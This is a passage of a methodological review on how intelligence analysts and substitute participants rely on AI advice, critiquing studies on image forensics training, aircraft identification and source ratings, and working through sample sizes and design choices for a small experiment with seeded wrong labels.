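The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS), a partnership between the National Security Agency (NSA) and North Carolina State University, recruited the analysts for the image study, which had an NSA co-author and Department of Defense funding. LAS also runs a summer workshop, where an outside researcher may meet someone who can later arrange access to analysts. According to NC State, the 2026 workshop brought together 27 people from government, industry and universities for eight weeks to work on AI agents that could help analysts make sense of very large datasets.

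Researchers can also work with a scientist inside a defence ministry. David Mandel, who scored the Canadian forecasts and tested British analysts on the invented tribes, works for Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence ministry's research agency. The forecasting study took little of the analysts' time because they had already recorded their probabilities at work. Mandel also led a NATO research group on how intelligence organisations communicate uncertainty. Through groups like this, researchers can meet defence scientists from other member countries, who may have access to analysts there.

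British defence science offers similar access to analysts. Dstl staff have observed and interviewed them at work, and the Ministry of Defence has sponsored outside research jointly with the US Army.

Retired analysts are easier to recruit because they don't need a manager's consent and can take part at home. They still have to protect classified information, and they may never have used the tools being studied. A study should therefore report when each analyst retired and what software they had used.

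An unclassified replica of the task, such as the invented tribes or a set of public photographs, makes all of these routes easier. A researcher without a clearance can then run the study on an ordinary computer and release the material, as Kamali and colleagues did with their images, code and anonymised data. But analysts may behave differently when nothing depends on their answers.

### Thirty-two analysts judging photographs

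In a June 2026 paper, Kamali and colleagues asked whether a short training session would help US government analysts tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each of the 32 analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote session taught by an expert, and then judged 40 more. The expert used 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones to point out signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and impossible shadows.

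The researchers counterbalanced the test images by dividing all 97 into two sets and randomly assigning each analyst to see set A before the training and set B afterwards, or the reverse. Otherwise, an easier second set could have looked like an effect of the training.

The analysts made 2,544 usable judgments. Kamali and colleagues report that baseline accuracy was 72 percent and that the training raised it by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute most of the gain to real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, compared with 4 on AI-generated ones.

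However, their own regression results imply a smaller gain. They give the following accuracy for the two groups.

| Group | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A first | 72% (set A) | 73% (set B) | +1 |
| Set B first | 68% (set B) | 78% (set A) | +10 |

The average change is 5.5 points. The reported 9 points is the difference between the two groups' changes, which mostly reflects how much the two sets differed in difficulty. If set A were 4.5 points easier than set B and the training had no effect, the first group would lose 4.5 points, the second would gain 4.5, and the difference would still be 9.

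By the same calculation, accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and only about 3 on real ones, which changes the conclusion about which images the training helped with. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients, but other results in the paper agree with them. The reported gains were 9.2 points for analysts with no experience of digital forensics, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more than a year, which also average about 5.5.

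The training probably helped. The analysts' d′ for telling real from AI-generated images rose by 0.36 (p = .003) when averaged over the two orders, which removes the difference between the sets. Nobody retested the analysts days or weeks later, so the study cannot show how long the improvement lasts.

The experiment measured how well analysts distinguished real images from AI-generated ones. It did not measure reliance on a tool, because the analysts never saw a detector's verdict. An analyst who is good at spotting fakes might still defer to a detector that wrongly labels a real photograph AI-generated. A two-stage version of the experiment could measure this deference. The interface already recorded an answer and a confidence rating for each image, so most of the necessary software exists.

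### Six analysts evaluating a tool from a video

In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) asked analysts about CISpaces, a prototype that analysts use to draw diagrams linking evidence to hypotheses and marking which claims conflict. The software then works out which sets of claims can be accepted together. It also records the source of each piece of information and can collect reports from the public. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work.

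Before the evaluation, the researchers held a three-hour discussion with five experienced analysts from an international agency. Above all, these analysts wanted a new tool to save them time. Two American analysts also helped write an unclassified test scenario about an illness and an explosion at a pumping station in a fictional city. The scenario left open whether contaminated water had caused the explosion or a bomb had contaminated the water.

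Six other analysts, from Britain and the United States, then watched a 10-minute video of CISpaces applied to a similar scenario and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Most median ratings were favourable, including those for usefulness and intention to adopt the tool. The open answers were more critical. One analyst wrote that building the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold". Another said that analysts often mistake several reports of one piece of information for separate pieces, which is a good reason to record its origin.

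Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the methods in CISpaces may improve analysts' performance, but they did not measure performance. The six participants never used the tool, so their ratings show only what they expected of it. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of what influenced analysts' intention to adopt it. In the model, analysts found the tool less useful when they thought it improved the quality of their work, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They blame the small sample and treat the results as tentative, though six people may be too few to support even tentative conclusions.

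The study does not measure reliance either, because participants never had to accept or reject the software's conclusions. A follow-up could use the fictional case in a two-stage protocol, with a version of CISpaces that sometimes supports the wrong hypothesis.

### Interviews and observation

Interviews are easier to arrange than experiments, and the published ones cover more tools. Dorton and Harper interviewed 29 people. Dstl's staff spoke to intelligence experts, watched them work with both old systems and new AI, and consulted analysts outside defence. Some analysts who worked with AI said it felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". That complaint suggests they were checking the AI's work, but it doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes.

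Britain's Alan Turing Institute also consulted people with an interest in machine learning for national security. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the institute concluded in its report that the technology could help analysts sort and prioritise data, but that much depends on the analyst's expertise. The institute also advised organisations to study analysts' real working conditions before introducing such tools. Consultations like this can help a researcher choose a realistic task.

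Researchers can also observe analysts as they make a judgment. In *Role of Automated Open Source Systems in the Intelligence Analysis*, Thomas, Damera and Haselkorn asked one expert in political analysis to think aloud while he assessed the stability of the uranium-mining region of northern Niger. He had access to output from a commercial system that partly automates the analysis of public sources. An analyst who thinks aloud may mention doubts that he would have forgotten by the time of an interview, but talking may also make him work more carefully than usual.

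One expert cannot show how analysts in general behave, but the method would combine well with seeded errors. If the expert accepted a false claim, the recording might show whether he considered checking it or never doubted it.

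## Using cadets, students and crowdworkers in place of analysts

Cleared analysts are hard to recruit, so researchers usually study reliance in students, cadets and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), who need no clearance and can take part in large numbers. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In a few studies, professionals or cadets did the same task as members of the public, and the findings show how misleading results from such substitutes can be.

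### What a substitute has to share with an analyst

Knowledge of the task affects how often a person disagrees with a tool and how sensible it is to accept its answers. Suppose a detector is right on 80 percent of images. An analyst who is right on 90 percent without the tool would lose accuracy by accepting every label, but a student who is right on 55 percent would gain 25 points. The student has good reason to accept nearly every label, so her acceptance rate is a poor guide to the analyst's.

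Analysts also learn to check sources and to expect deception. A crowdworker who has never heard of decoys has no reason to suspect that a truck has been disguised as a launcher. An analyst who has used the detector for months may also know that it does badly on camouflaged sites, which a student won't know unless the instructions say so.

Accountability and stakes also differ. An analyst has to defend her judgment to a supervisor, which may make her check more carefully or follow the tool because that is easier to defend. People may die if she misses a launcher, while a crowdworker who misses one may lose a small bonus.

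Researchers can partly make up for students' inexperience by training them to read the images as accurately as analysts do and showing them where the detector succeeds and fails on a few hundred examples. Real accountability and stakes are much harder to create in an hour's session.

### Professionals who took less advice

One experiment compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 crowdworkers. Most of the professionals worked for the government or its contractors, though not necessarily as analysts. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice and answered again. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

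The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the crowdworkers did. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations, so if the weights in both groups were normally distributed, the average crowdworker gave the advice more weight than about 73 percent of the professionals did. The crowdworkers also gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. A researcher who had tested only crowdworkers would have wrongly expected the professionals to favour the algorithm.

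Adding students would not have exposed the mistake, because their results agreed with those of the other convenience sample and differed from the professionals'. When the same researchers showed the photograph to people recruited through a university (median age 21), they gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.50 and another person's advice 0.35.

When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the crowdworkers' final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals', and the researchers concluded that the professionals had lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. However, this result rests on three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12 percent chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and they were imposed on 29 December. The professionals were also older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men, so their profession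 may not fully explain why they used advice differently.

Researchers' intuitions are a weak guide to how analysts differ from the people who stand in for them in studies. In one experiment, 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, predicted how crowdworkers would use advice about romantic attraction. They expected the crowdworkers to give an algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than advice from people, but the crowdworkers gave it about 0.11 more. Since specialists can get the direction wrong even for crowdworkers, studies should not assume without evidence that analysts will behave like the public.

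Experience can strengthen a bias. Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave intelligence agents and college students risky choices that described the same outcomes as gains or as losses, such as 200 of 600 people saved or 400 of 600 lost. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident in their decisions. The experiment did not involve AI, but an AI tool's accuracy can also be described as 90 percent right or 10 percent wrong. A test on students might underestimate how much that wording affects analysts.

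### How analysts and non-experts read source ratings

The closest comparison that used working intelligence analysts concerns ratings of human and other sources, not advice from software. In the Admiralty Code, which NATO countries use, a letter from A to E grades the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 5 grades the information's credibility. A report rated A5 is improbable but comes from a completely reliable source, while one rated E1 comes from an unreliable source but is confirmed by others. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British analysts, and then 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States, to judge information from these codes alone. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy the information was likely to be, and how likely they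 would be to use it.

| | Analysts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Already knew the rating scales | 62% | 13% |
| Effect of source reliability on ratings | .51 | .27 |
| Effect of information credibility on ratings | .48 | .26 |
| Which they rated more accurate, A5 or E1 | E1 | No clear difference |
| Pairs in which the better source clearly earned more trust | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The effects in the table are generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the code accounts for. Both groups gave higher ratings to information with better codes, and both relied more on the source when judging trustworthiness. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the groups judge similarly. The effects did run in the same direction, but they were nearly twice as large among analysts. Non-experts may have found the codes less meaningful or answered less carefully.

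Participants also rated the same codes twice so that the researchers could measure each person's consistency. An earlier study of analysts had found the most consistent ratings when letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5. Kelly and colleagues used a different error formula and found the least error when letter and number differed moderately, as in A3. They found this pattern in their analysts, their non-experts and the earlier study's data when they reanalysed it, so the choice of formula changed the conclusion here more than the choice of participants did.

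A tool's confidence figure is somewhat like a source rating, since both indicate how far to rely on a piece of information. Non-experts could therefore help a researcher find out whether analysts are likely to respond to a confidence figure, but probably not how strongly. Even this is uncertain, because participants saw codes without reports. With a real report, analysts could also have used their knowledge of the subject, which is where they should differ most from the public. Kelly and colleagues add that an experienced analyst is not necessarily an expert in the Admiralty Code.

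The amount of material may also matter. In two other studies, analysts received new information about the reliability of their sources after forming a judgment. Comparing the studies suggests that analysts were less likely to change their minds significantly when they had a lot of information to analyse. The studies also used different reliability scales, which may explain the difference instead. But if the amount of material is the reason, a short test with two or three reports would exaggerate how much a warning about a source affects analysts at work.

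### Aircraft identification by 9,000 adults

The largest experiment on AI advice in a national security task used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants compared an aircraft's features, such as the shape of its wing tips and tail, with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

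Each participant began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After giving their first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change that answer. The source was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomised whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

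Participants switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. That percentage is out of all such rounds, including those in which the recommendation matched their first answer. If the advice was right half the time at random, it contradicted participants in about half the rounds, however skilled they were, so they switched in up to about 46 percent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent near the middle and 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

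But a lower switch rate does not necessarily mean better judgment. The estimate for the top of the index is also based on few people. The average score was 0.23, the highest was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The researchers justified using members of the public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently from the people who would do it in practice. A repetition of the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers, partly tested this assumption.

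### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take the survey. The 236 who completed it earned a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course's points. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results on advice come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

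| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge of AI (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of wrong-advice rounds, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all these rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

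The adjusted figures are about twice as high as the raw ones, mainly because they exclude rounds with right advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice accuracy, trust and background in AI. The cadets' adjusted odds of switching to wrong advice were 39 percent of the public's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 percent. The two groups probably differed, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

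The nearly equal trust scores would not have predicted this result, and the two groups' opinions differed despite them. People who thought AI was generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points among the public, but were outnumbered by 7 points among cadets. Cadets were more likely to consider AI dangerous but less likely to call it sinister, and such differences can cancel out in an average.

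Kahn and colleagues also regard the cadets as better calibrated because they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These rates are hard to interpret, since the overall switch rates given with them are only about half of those in the paper's tables. Calling the cadets' behaviour calibrated is also a problem, because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The researchers randomised whether advice was right separately from the description, so favouring that adviser, though sensible in ordinary life, did not help cadets tell right advice from wrong.

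### What the "algorithm aversion" rate counts

Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the public. Judging by the published counts, the person may have already agreed with the AI in most of these "rejections."

The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The reported total is 516. The same calculation gives 1,560 for the public, close to the reported 1,592. A filter that removed agreements would have cut these totals roughly in half, so the reported figures rule one out.

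If half of the advice was right, the cadets received right advice about 258 times, and the 229 cases of "aversion" are 89 percent of those. For all 229 to be rejections of right advice, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in at least 89 percent of those rounds, although they had been right 77 percent of the time in practice. The 229 far more likely include cases in which cadets were right at first, saw that the AI agreed and had no reason to switch. The public's 718 cases are 90 percent of about 796 rounds, which points to the same explanation. This explanation is an inference from the counts, and the paper does not state it.

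The true rates of rejection could differ considerably between the two groups. If both were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets would have been wrong at first in about 59 of their 258 rounds with right advice, and kept the wrong answer in about 30 of those, or 51 percent. The public would have kept it in about 304 of 382 such rounds, or 80 percent. On these figures, the cadets would have been much more willing to accept a correction.

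That result is too fragile to rely on. The same assumptions imply that, when advice contradicted their first answers, members of the public accepted 35 percent of the wrong advice but only 20 percent of the right advice, which would be strange. Accuracy may have fallen under time pressure, or the advice may not have split evenly, and a small change in either would alter the estimates considerably. The calculation does show that 44.4 and 45.1 percent are not evidence of equal aversion. Counts of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer would settle the question.

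The same denominator makes the difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public look smaller. Wrong advice can mislead only people who start with the right answer, and the cadets probably started with it more often. If accuracy matched practice scores, then among cases where people started with the right answer and got wrong advice, the cadets gave up the right answer in about 10 percent and the public in about 35 percent.

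### Explanations for the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may have made them more careful with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presented a training effect as a finding. The experiment had no group of cadets without the training, so it cannot show what the training did. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people who scored higher on the index of AI background should also have followed wrong advice less often, but the index made no detectable difference in the researchers' statistical model.

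A simpler explanation is that the cadets could do the task. The public was right in 52 percent of practice rounds, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to that of an AI described as extensively tested. Calling it automation bias when she switches to the AI's answer is harsh, since she could not have known that the AI was right only about half the time. In the full sample of 9,000, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

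Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, and the difference between the groups remained. But practice accuracy is a crude measure of skill because it comes from only five two-choice questions. Someone who is guessing can get four right while a skilled person gets three, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of skill.

Some members of the public may also not have been trying. Someone who clicks at random has a 50 percent chance of starting with the right answer and the same chance of ending with the wrong one, so random clicking produces "automation bias" in 25 percent of rounds with wrong advice. If 59 percent of the public had clicked at random and the rest had behaved like the cadets, the public's rate would have been about 18 percent, close to the observed rate. There is no evidence that so many people did this, but the practice scores do not rule it out.

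The two groups are also harder to compare because the public took the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The researchers reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI probably had not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from tools released in between. Cadets who had seen chatbots make confident mistakes might have been more suspicious of any AI, regardless of their military training.

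The groups differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and was 57 percent women, compared with 28 percent of the cadets. The cadets took part at the request of their course director. Surveying American university students in 2025, with the same practice and reward, would have removed several of these differences at little cost.

### Which results carry over to analysts

Cadets are training to lead soldiers, and their task differed from an analyst's work. It gave them 10 seconds and a guide to the correct answer, while an analyst may spend a day on conflicting reports with no guide. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is also "probably not representative of the average military right now".

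Some effects found in non-analysts probably have the same direction in analysts. Analysts and non-experts both gave higher ratings to information with better source codes. Cadets and the full public sample both switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested, although among the public the effect was only about 1.7 percentage points for AI advice. Analysts will probably also respond to a statement about a tool's testing, so an agency should make sure that the statement is true.

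The two comparisons of advice-taking also had similar results. National security professionals took less advice than crowdworkers, and cadets switched their answers less than the public. Experiments on the public may therefore overestimate how often analysts accept a tool's wrong advice and underestimate how often they reject its right advice. This inference is more tentative because neither comparison separated the effect of professional experience from differences in age, sex, skill or effort.

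Effect sizes and rates measured in other groups should not be assumed to hold for analysts. The effect of source codes was nearly twice as large among analysts as among non-experts, and cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. An agency that used the public's rate of 18 percent to forecast its own analysts' behavior could be wrong by a factor of two, even if the task and tool were the same. The cadets and the public had similar trust scores, so similar scores don't show that two groups will follow wrong advice equally often.

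The crowdworkers' preference for an algorithm over people should not be generalized to analysts, because the professionals did not share it. The experiments give no basis for estimating how analysts behave after months with the same tool, under a supervisor's review or against an adversary trying to deceive them, because none of the experiments tested these conditions. The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, because every question was about an aircraft already on the screen.

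Substitutes are still useful for preparing a study. Testing it on students can show that the instructions are confusing, a planted error is impossible to find, or the task is so hard that everyone guesses. If the aircraft experiment had required participants to get, say, eight of ten practice rounds right before continuing, its results would have been much easier to apply to people who know their job.

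## Designing an experiment for a small number of analysts

Suppose Helen gets permission to test 32 analysts for one session each, using a simulated detector whose labels she writes herself. She can't make up for a weak design by recruiting another 300 people, as she could with crowdworkers. What she can learn depends largely on when the analysts see the labels, how many of the labels are wrong and how she divides the images among the analysts.

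### Asking for a first answer

Helen needs the analysts' first answers to calculate switch rates and the relative scores, but asking for them may change how much the analysts rely on the detector. Experiments have found changes in both directions.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 online participants to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. About half saw an AI's prediction at once, and the rest made their own prediction before seeing it. The odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction were about 58 percent higher among those who answered first. The AI was wrong about only four students, the same four for everyone, so the effect might not hold for other cases. In their earlier experiment on meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

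Professionals also relied less on an AI when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. This is weak evidence (p = .07), and the researchers estimated that they had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the kind of effect they sought.

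Of the two groups who answered first, the radiologists revised 5 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI, while Spillner's participants switched in 35 percent of disagreements. Experts may defend an answer once they have given it, though the tasks also differed. If analysts behave like the radiologists, a two-stage test will underestimate how often they accept wrong labels that are on the screen from the start.

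In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 people tried two well-known puzzles. They got 33 percent right without help, 49 percent with ChatGPT available immediately, and 67 percent when they could answer before consulting it. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment could not reveal over-reliance. The 41 people with immediate access also sent only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never asked for help. Answering first may have improved results mainly by making people consult the AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that Green and Chen's large 2019 study also found that answering first improved performance. Fogliato and colleagues describe that gain as marginal.

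Numerical estimates may follow a different pattern. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates were close to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who answered first were more accurate, but both groups did better than people without advice.

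### When real work has no first answer

If analysts normally open images with the boxes already drawn, Helen should show the labels at once and get her baseline from unaided judgments. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare radiologists' work with and without AI predictions. Helen could have each analyst judge 20 images without labels and 20 with them, swapping the two sets for half the group. Every image would get 16 judgments of each kind. If analysts give the detector's wrong answer 15 percent of the time when unaided and 35 percent when they see the label, the label raises that rate by about 20 percentage points.

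Analysts should see the unaided images first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that switching advice on and off at random from case to case gives biased results if using the tool changes people's later decisions. For example, an analyst who has just seen the detector miss a camouflaged launcher may search the next unaided image more carefully. Putting the unaided images first avoids this problem. Analysts may still improve with practice or get tired, so Helen should begin with some practice images and keep the session short.

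Helen could also split the analysts, with 16 answering before they see the labels and 16 seeing them from the start, to find out whether answering first changes their reliance. With groups that small, she would probably detect only a large difference.

### How many labels should be wrong

Over-reliance is visible only when the advice is wrong. If the real detector errs on 2 percent of images, about 26 of 1,280 judgments will be on wrongly labeled images, fewer than one per analyst. Raising the error rate to 20 percent gives Helen 256 such judgments, but her analysts are then using a much worse detector than the one she wants to study.

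In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers simulated the AI, which let them choose its error rate. Spillner and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 73 percent, although simple models easily exceed 95 percent on the same data. People had scored 70 percent in a preliminary test, so if the AI had been as accurate as those models, participants would have done best to accept nearly every prediction.

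People may rely less on a tool when it makes more mistakes, as Love and colleagues' participants did. But in the lie-detection experiment, people adjusted to the advisor's quality only when they were told it. The error rate probably affects reliance most when people can recognise the errors, as analysts often can.

Analysts may also miss a larger share of wrong labels when errors are rare, as people tend to do with rare targets in visual search. An analyst who catches 70 percent of wrong labels when one label in five is wrong might catch far fewer when one in fifty is wrong. The experiments by Spillner and Fogliato cannot test this, because each used a single error rate. Extra suspicion and more frequent errors would both make analysts look more careful in the test than they are at work, so Helen's measured over-reliance rate is probably too low.

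Helen could use a more realistic error rate if each analyst saw more images. With a 5 percent error rate, each analyst would need 160 images to see 8 wrong labels. At the pace of Kamali and colleagues' study (40 images in half an hour), that would take two hours, which she could spread over several sessions. A 2 percent rate would take five hours. If she has to use 20 percent, she should report the real detector's error rate beside it and avoid telling analysts that the simulated detector is as accurate as the real one.

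### What 256 judgments are worth

If each analyst sees 40 images and 20 percent of the labels are wrong, each sees 8 wrong labels, and 32 analysts make 256 informative judgments. These provide less information than 256 judgments by different people. An analyst who has accepted seven wrong labels will probably accept the eighth, so the eighth answer adds little information.

The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how alike one analyst's answers are. It is 0 if analysts differ only by chance and 1 if each analyst accepts either all the wrong labels or none. With m informative judgments from each of N analysts, the equivalent number of independent judgments is

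$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{256}{1+7\times0.1}=\frac{256}{1.7}\approx151$$

If the analysts accept 30 percent of the wrong labels, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{151}}\approx0.073$$

or about 7 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 37 percent. With 20 analysts the margin would be about 9 points, and with 40 it would be between 6 and 7.

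| Within-person correlation | Equivalent independent judgments | Margin around 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 6 points |
| 0.1 | 151 | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 83 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 57 | 12 points |
| 1 | 32 | 16 points |

A correlation of 0.1 means analysts' underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points around the average of 30. At 0.3, the standard deviation is about 25 points, which is plausible for a group that includes both Clara and Viktor. Helen won't know the correlation beforehand, so planning for 0.3 is safer. At 0.3, doubling the number of images per analyst would reduce the margin only from 10 points to 9, while doubling the number of analysts would reduce it to 7.

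Comparing two groups takes much more data than estimating one rate. If 16 analysts use one display and 16 use another, with a correlation of 0.1, the difference must be a little over 20 points for Helen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If every analyst uses both displays, with 20 images on each, she can detect a difference of about 15 points, provided the displays affect everyone similarly. A small study should therefore test the same people under each condition where possible, and counterbalance the image sets, as Kamali and colleagues did before and after their training.

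### Differences between images

The 7-point margin applies only to the eight wrong labels in the test. If Helen wants to generalise to other wrong labels, she also has to allow for some labels fooling nearly everyone and others fooling almost nobody. Suppose answers to the same image have a correlation of 0.1 too. The variance of the measured rate is then

$$0.3\times0.7\left(\frac{0.1}{32}+\frac{0.1}{8}+\frac{0.8}{256}\right)\approx0.0039$$

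The bracketed terms come from differences between analysts, differences between images, and the remaining chance variation. The margin rises to 12 points, mostly because there are only eight wrong labels.

Since Helen writes the labels, she can fix much of this without taking more of the analysts' time. She makes five versions of the test, each with wrong labels on a different eight of the 40 images, and gives each version to six or seven analysts. Each analyst still sees eight wrong labels, but the group sees a wrong label on every one of the 40 images, and the margin falls to about 8 points. All 40 images must be ones that a detector could plausibly get wrong, because no analyst would believe a launcher label on an empty field.

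The analysis should allow for both kinds of difference. A common choice is a mixed model:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_i+w_j$$

Here p is the probability that analyst i accepts the wrong label on image j, and x is 1 for the new display and 0 for the old one. The term u is higher for analysts who accept more wrong labels, and w is higher for images whose wrong labels are more convincing. Spillner and colleagues used a model with both terms, but their study had four wrong predictions, too few to show much about how such cases vary. Kamali and colleagues' main model accounted for similarity among one analyst's answers but not among different analysts' answers to the same image, which they examined separately.

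### Decisions to make before the first session

Preregistration matters more when a few people can change the result. Helen should register the main score and its formula, the statistical model and the rules for excluding people or trials. Hussein Keke and colleagues excluded 20 of their 150 participants for failing an attention check or giving inconsistent answers. Excluding the same proportion would remove four of Helen's analysts, and if she chose them after seeing the results, her choice could change the conclusion. If she has to alter the plan, she should report what changed and when, as Kamali and colleagues did.

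Helen should also expect to lose some participants and trials. Fogliato and colleagues selected 24 radiologists, and 19 took part. At that rate, Helen should invite about 40 analysts to get 32. In 31 of the 102 trials with wrong advice in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, participants had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. A similar loss would leave Helen with about 178 of her 256 judgments. She can prevent this loss by keeping the "next" button disabled until the label has appeared.

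Analysts should get the same kind of feedback during the session as they get at work. They seldom get the immediate feedback that helped Li and Steyvers' participants, so Helen should normally withhold it. Spillner and colleagues gave none until the end so that it would not affect trust. Feedback would also show the analysts how often Helen's simulated detector is wrong, and her average would then combine decisions made before and after they learned this.

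### Repeated sessions

A single session cannot show whether reliance adjusts over weeks. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with behaviour changing over repeated use. They recommend separating the effect of using a tool for the first time from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose analysts are right 70 percent of the time without the detector, 78 percent the first time they use it and 74 percent after a month. The immediate effect is +8 points, the effect of getting used to it is −4, and the total is +4. If analysts who lose the detector after a month score 67 percent, while those who never had it still score 70, using it has lowered their unaided accuracy by 3 points.

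The fall from 78 to 74 percent could mean that analysts have begun to accept everything or to ignore the detector. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Separate scores for over-reliance and under-reliance would also help.

To estimate all these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the tool at different times for different people. With five sessions, this requires ten schedules, so Helen would have about three analysts on each. They acknowledge that with few participants, it may be better to use two groups, one that always has the tool and one that never does, although this gives only the total effect.

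Helen can use a simpler design to study how analysts respond to an AI's error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors. In that study, reliance fell less than reported trust did. The review calls for research over repeated interactions, because a single error shows little about how reliance develops.

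In Helen's version, all the analysts complete a first session without feedback. At the start of the second, she reveals the correct label for one image, which the detector labelled wrongly for a random half of the analysts and correctly for the rest. She then records which labels they accept and how accurate they expect the detector to be, that day and a week later. Comparing each analyst's results with those from their own first session removes some of the differences between people, but with 16 analysts in each group, Helen will still detect only large changes.

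An analyst may be right to lower her estimate of the labels' accuracy only slightly after an error. If she has checked 20 labels and found 16 correct, one more error lowers the observed accuracy from 80 to 76 percent. Cutting her estimate to 50 percent would be an overreaction, unless the error reveals a weakness that affects many other images.

### What a report must state

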